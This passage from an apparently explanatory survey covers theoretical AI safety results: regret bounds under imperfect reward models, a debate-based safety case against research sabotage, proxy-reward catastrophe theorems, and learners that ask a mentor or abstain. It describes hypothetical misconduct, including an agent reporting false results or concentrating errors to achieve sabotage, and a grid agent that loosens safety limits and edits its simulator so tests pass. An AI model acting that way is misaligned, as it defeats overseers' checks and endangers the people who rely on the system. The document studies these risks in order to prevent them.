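The proof covers only convex losses, which neural networks don't have. Christiano argues informally that training difficulties would hold back the aligned model too, so the fair comparator is the best model training can find. He also requires that AI systems cannot quickly corrupt their own training or take resources from people. Low stakes do not guarantee safety, because a situation can deteriorate through thousands of small steps that nobody understands.

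Above all, the argument assumes that the feedback on actual decisions is right, at least on average. Christiano assumes this to separate finding a good objective from making a model follow it reliably. He concedes that nobody can compute $U_t$ exactly, because the facts that show whether a decision was good may emerge only years later. His practical aim is to do as well as an aligned model, judged by the evidence available at the time.

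A persistent error in the reward model breaks the assumption even when each decision has low stakes. Retraining then raises the system's scores from the reward model, but the true loss can keep growing in proportion to $T$.

Regret also depends on whether the system gets feedback on decisions it did not make, as in the comparison of Hedge with EXP3. According to the Arbital essay, regret grows with the logarithm of the number of alternatives when the system gets this feedback, and in proportion to their number when it doesn't. Suppose every question has one right answer, and one of 1,000 policies always gives it. A learner that is told the right answer after each round can give the most popular answer among the policies that have always been right so far. Each time the learner is wrong, it eliminates at least half of those policies, so it makes at most nine mistakes. If it is told only whether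 its own answer was right, it may make 999.

With limited information about alternatives, regret falls between what it would be with full information and what it would be with none. A reward model supplies such information, and its errors determine how much it actually reduces regret. If one mistake causes a loss of 1,000, though, even nine mistakes may be too many.

### A safety case that relies on low stakes

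A safety case sets out a developer's reasons and evidence for believing that a particular use of a system is safe. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI research agent inside an AI company. The goal is to show that the agent won't sabotage research, for example by reporting false results.

The agent works in an offline datacentre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and returns something like a research paper. The developers then reset the datacentre. They train the agent through debate, in which two AI systems argue about an answer and a human or simulated judge picks the winner. The argument has four main claims:

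1. Training has brought the agent close to the best possible play in the debate game.
2. An agent that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small share $\varepsilon'$ of cases.
3. Continued training during deployment keeps the error rate from drifting past a set limit.
4. At that error rate, the agent cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

The last two claims use Christiano's argument. In a footnote, Buhl and colleagues give a version of the bound that allows for imperfect feedback:

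$$O\big(\rho k\sqrt T+\rho\varepsilon' T\big).$$

This bound has the same form as the earlier one, with a learning term and a reward-model error term. If $\rho$ and $k$ are both 1 and the agent is wrong 1 per cent of the time, the error term overtakes the learning term after 10,000 decisions. After a million decisions, the learning term is 1,000 and the error term is 10,000.

To support the fourth claim, developers would estimate how many bad actions successful sabotage takes and show that the agent can't take that many in one run. An average error rate alone doesn't establish this. Suppose each run has 1,000 actions, an average of 1 per cent are bad, and sabotage takes 30 bad actions. The average run then contains ten. If errors were independent, a run would almost never contain 30, but an agent that concentrated its errors could make 30 in a third of its runs and none in the others. Retraining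 within each run and resetting the datacentre afterwards are meant to prevent the agent from coordinating its errors in this way.

Replacing true feedback with a reward model would most directly weaken the second claim. Buhl and colleagues expect random judging errors to average out over training, but not systematic ones. They therefore need limits on how far human judgement departs from reality and how far the simulated judge departs from human judgement. A reward model can have both kinds of error. Its contribution to $\varepsilon'$ also depends on its errors on the outputs that training selects, which may be much larger than its errors on an ordinary test set.

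Errors in the reward model would also weaken other claims. Buhl and colleagues want evidence that the agent has not avoided strategies that would earn a high reward, but they note that more exploration may not improve results if the reward function is bad. Continued training would also keep the agent's scores high without ensuring that its answers stay correct.

Buhl and colleagues don't think the argument is strong with current techniques, and they expect good human input to be one of its hardest parts. They also doubt that the most dangerous superhuman systems will be low-stakes. One of their ideas for such systems is to check candidate actions before the agent takes them, so that a mistake can produce feedback without doing damage. For a support desk, that would mean testing a command on a copy of the customer's system.

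### When optimising a fixed proxy leads to catastrophe

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study an agent with much more power over events. Its designer gives it a proxy reward, such as a reward model. The agent learns how its environment works, then chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The true reward lies between −1 and 1 and depends only on the outcome, which may be a whole sequence of events.

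They define catastrophe using two baselines. The contemporary value $V_0$ is the best average true reward from a policy chosen without any knowledge of the environment or the true reward. For instance, a robot run by an untrained neural network would probably just fall over, which is useless but harmless. The primordial value $\bar V$ is the best average true reward from skilfully pursuing a goal unrelated to the true one. A superintelligent robot pursuing a random goal might rearrange the world beyond recognition. Performance is catastrophic if the average true reward falls below a chosen safety threshold $V^\dagger$, which lies between $\bar V+\bar\sigma/2$ and $V_0$, where $\bar\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true reward under the unrelated goal.

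Causing a catastrophe in this sense requires a capable agent. In the paper's example, a coding agent manages an electricity grid's software, and its proxy rewards it for keeping outages low and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them. It then changes the simulator so that the tests still pass. An incompetent agent would be unlikely to get a code change accepted.

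The main theorem gives the least information about the true reward $r^*$ that a proxy $\hat r$ must contain to avoid catastrophe:

$$I(r^*;\hat r)\ge \frac1p\left[V^\dagger\log_2\frac{V^\dagger}{q}+(1-V^\dagger)\log_2\frac{1-V^\dagger}{1-q}\right],\qquad q=\bar V+\frac{\bar\sigma}{2}.$$

The left-hand side is the mutual information in bits. Each outcome has a probability that a capable agent could bring it about, averaged over possible environments, and $p$ is the largest of these averages.

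Suppose $V^\dagger$ is 0.5, $q$ is 0.001 and $p$ is one in a million. The bracket comes to about 4 bits, so the proxy needs at least 4 million bits. Each comparison supplies at most one bit, so the proxy would need at least as many comparisons.

A simple case shows where the multiplication comes from. Suppose one outcome in 1,000 is safe, the outcomes are sorted at random into a million groups, and the environment makes only one group attainable. The agent will pick the outcome in that group that the proxy ranks highest. For that outcome to be safe half the time, the proxy needs about 4 bits of information about the group. Because the designer doesn't know which group the agent will face, the proxy needs this information for every group, which comes to about 4 million bits.

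The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is safe tells the designer nothing about similar ones. A second theorem lets the designer group outcomes into known clusters, where all outcomes in a cluster have the same reward. The bound keeps its form, but $p$ now measures how easily an agent can reach a cluster. Marklund and colleagues argue that clustering may hardly help, because similar outcomes may all be attainable in the same environments, but this is a strong assumption. If one cluster contained every outcome in which the customer's files survive, an agent could reach it in almost any environment. With $p$ near 1, the required information would fall from 4 million bits to about 4.

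They also prove that a weak agent can be both safe and useful. They add a KL penalty that keeps the agent close to a random choice among the best uninformed policies. Then, however few bits the proxy may contain, some proxy and some strength of optimisation give an average true reward above $V_0$. The only extra condition is that some of those policies sometimes turn out better than others.

This result supports the earlier advice to limit optimisation, but it doesn't give a developer a specific limit to use. It proves that a suitable proxy exists, but not that a particular reward model is suitable, and the improvement over $V_0$ may be tiny. Safety here also means safety on average, so individual outcomes can still be disastrous.

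### Whether fresh labels escape the theorem

The theorem assumes that the designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about its environment. Repeated relabelling breaks this assumption, because the new labels concern what the agent has done in its actual environment. In the example with a million groups, a designer who could see which group was attainable would need only about 4 bits.

But the labels have to arrive in time to prevent harm. An outcome in the theorem can be everything that happens after deployment. If the agent destroys the customer's data on the first day, a label on the second day corrects the reward model but does not restore the data. The reward model is fixed between updates, as in the theorem, so safety depends on how much damage the policy can do before the next update. Christiano's $\rho k$ measures the same danger.

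The theorem's other conditions also fit some uses better than others. They fit poorly when a reward model scores a single reply by its text. The learner can write any text in any environment, so if rewards are independent, optimising a random score is no worse on average than picking a text at random. There is then no gap between the two baselines, and so no catastrophe in the paper's sense. The conditions fit much better when an agent runs commands on customers' machines for weeks and is rewarded for the final result. Even then, the theorem assumes that the agent knows its environment and optimises the proxy fully, whereas developers usually stop training early or penalise distance from the base policy.

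Marklund and colleagues suggest continual updating as a possible remedy, with the designer commenting on the agent's behaviour and the agent asking about outcomes it is unsure of. They leave open when this would prevent catastrophe, and whether a model whose training has stopped can be dangerous in the same way.

### Asking for help

A learner cannot find out by trial and error which actions are irreversible. If one untried action leads to permanent success and another to permanent failure, and nothing distinguishes them in advance, a learner choosing for itself can only guess. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, therefore let the learner see what a mentor would do.

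They also replace the sum of rewards with a product. Let $\mu_t$ be the probability that the learner avoids catastrophe in round $t$, given that none has happened before. The probability of avoiding it throughout is

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t.$$

If the risk of catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 per round, the average loss looks negligible, but the chance of a catastrophe over 10,000 rounds is 63 per cent. A regret bound that grows more slowly than the number of rounds, $T$, is not enough here. The total extra risk, compared with the mentor's, has to approach zero as $T$ grows.

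The learner never sees the risk, only the mentor's demonstrations, so it needs some way to transfer them to new inputs. Plaut and colleagues assume what they call local generalisation. If $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy, then for any two inputs $x$ and $x'$,

$$\big|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x))-\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\big|\le L\,\|x-x'\|.$$

An action that the mentor chose for one input is thus nearly as safe as the mentor's own choice for a similar input. This could fail at a support desk when two customers send almost the same message but only one has a backup. A command that repairs that customer's machine might erase the other customer's only copy of their data. For the claim to hold, the representation of the input would have to treat the two cases as very different.

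Local generalisation alone is not enough. Suppose inputs lie between 0 and 1 and fall into 10,000 equal sections, each with its own safe action. A learner that asks far fewer than 10,000 questions has to guess in most sections. In the paper's construction with $L=1$, each wrong guess adds an average risk of 1 in 40,000. If half the guesses are wrong, the learner's chance of getting through a million rounds is about 4 in a million, even though the mentor would be perfectly safe.

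The positive result also requires the mentor's policy to belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn. The learner runs a version of Hedge on that class and queries the mentor at random times to update Hedge's weights. It also queries the mentor whenever the current input is too far from every earlier input for which the mentor chose the action the learner now proposes. Hedge limits how often the learner departs from the mentor's choice, and the distance rule limits the damage from each departure.

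Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, generalise the method to other learning algorithms. If inputs have $n$ dimensions, the total extra risk is of order $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$ and the number of questions is of order $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. For a million rounds, leaving out constants and logarithms, the rates are:

| Dimensions $n$ | Total extra risk | Questions to the mentor |
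|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 32,000 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 534,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 993,000 |

With 1,000 dimensions, a plausible size for a text embedding, the learner would query almost every input and still have no useful guarantee. The method therefore needs to measure familiarity in fewer dimensions.

The later paper also covers tasks in which actions change what happens next and nobody can reset the environment. Ordinary regret can be misleading in these tasks because it measures the comparator's performance on the inputs that the learner's actions produced. Once an answer has destroyed the customer's data, no policy can do well, so the learner's further regret is zero. Plaut and colleagues instead compare the learner with a mentor who starts from the same point and acts independently. They prove that both this regret and the number of questions can grow more slowly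 than $T$.

### Abstaining when nobody can help

Sometimes no mentor is available but the learner can safely do nothing. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) study a learner that can abstain for a reward of 0 or follow an existing policy, whose reward is at most 1 and has no lower limit. They assume that this reward changes gradually with the input and is positive on the most familiar input, and that inputs come independently from a fixed distribution. When the learner abstains, it does not observe what the policy would have earned.

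A learner has to be cautious from the first round. If the average distance of inputs from the familiar one is infinite, a learner that always acts in round one has infinite expected regret under some reward function. But if every input is extremely unfamiliar, no learner can explore safely, and regret grows in proportion to $T$.

The algorithm of Liaw and Plaut works only within a distance of $\ln T$ from the familiar input, or about 14 for a million rounds. It divides this region into small cubes and follows the policy in each until the evidence shows that the policy does harm there. Outside the region it always abstains. Its regret is at most of order

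$$(L+\sigma^2)\,T^{\frac{n+1}{n+2}}(\ln T)^{n+1}+T\,P\big(\|x\|\ge\ln T\big),$$

where $L$ is the fastest rate at which the reward can change with the input and $\sigma$ measures the noise in the rewards. The last term is the price of abstaining on unfamiliar inputs.

The bound grows more slowly than $T$ for any fixed distribution, but it can take a long time to become useful. A learner that always abstains has regret of at most $T$. With one dimension, $L+\sigma^2=1$ and a constant of 1, the first term of the bound falls below $T$ only after about 24 million rounds. The bound also requires the learner to know $L$ and $\sigma^2$ in advance.

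Some newer results drop the assumption that all inputs come from one distribution. Montasser (2026), in *Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention*, lets an adversary insert inputs among ordinary ones without telling the learner which they are. The learner is penalized for abstaining on ordinary inputs but not on inserted ones. For suitable classes of classifiers, the learner can keep both its excess mistakes and its abstentions on ordinary inputs to order $T^{2/3}$ over $T$ rounds, or about 10,000 each in a million rounds, ignoring constants, logarithms and the complexity of the class.

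*Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026) proves that some trade-off between mistakes and wrongful abstentions is unavoidable. For any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, a learner can be forced into mistakes of order $T^\alpha$ or wrongful abstentions of order $T^{1-\alpha}$ over $T$ rounds. With $\alpha=1/2$, that means on the order of 1,000 of one or the other in a million rounds.

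Montasser's guarantee counts every mistake equally, whether it is a typo or an erased database. A support desk would still need a separate rule for commands that can destroy data, such as sending them to an engineer even when the question looks familiar.
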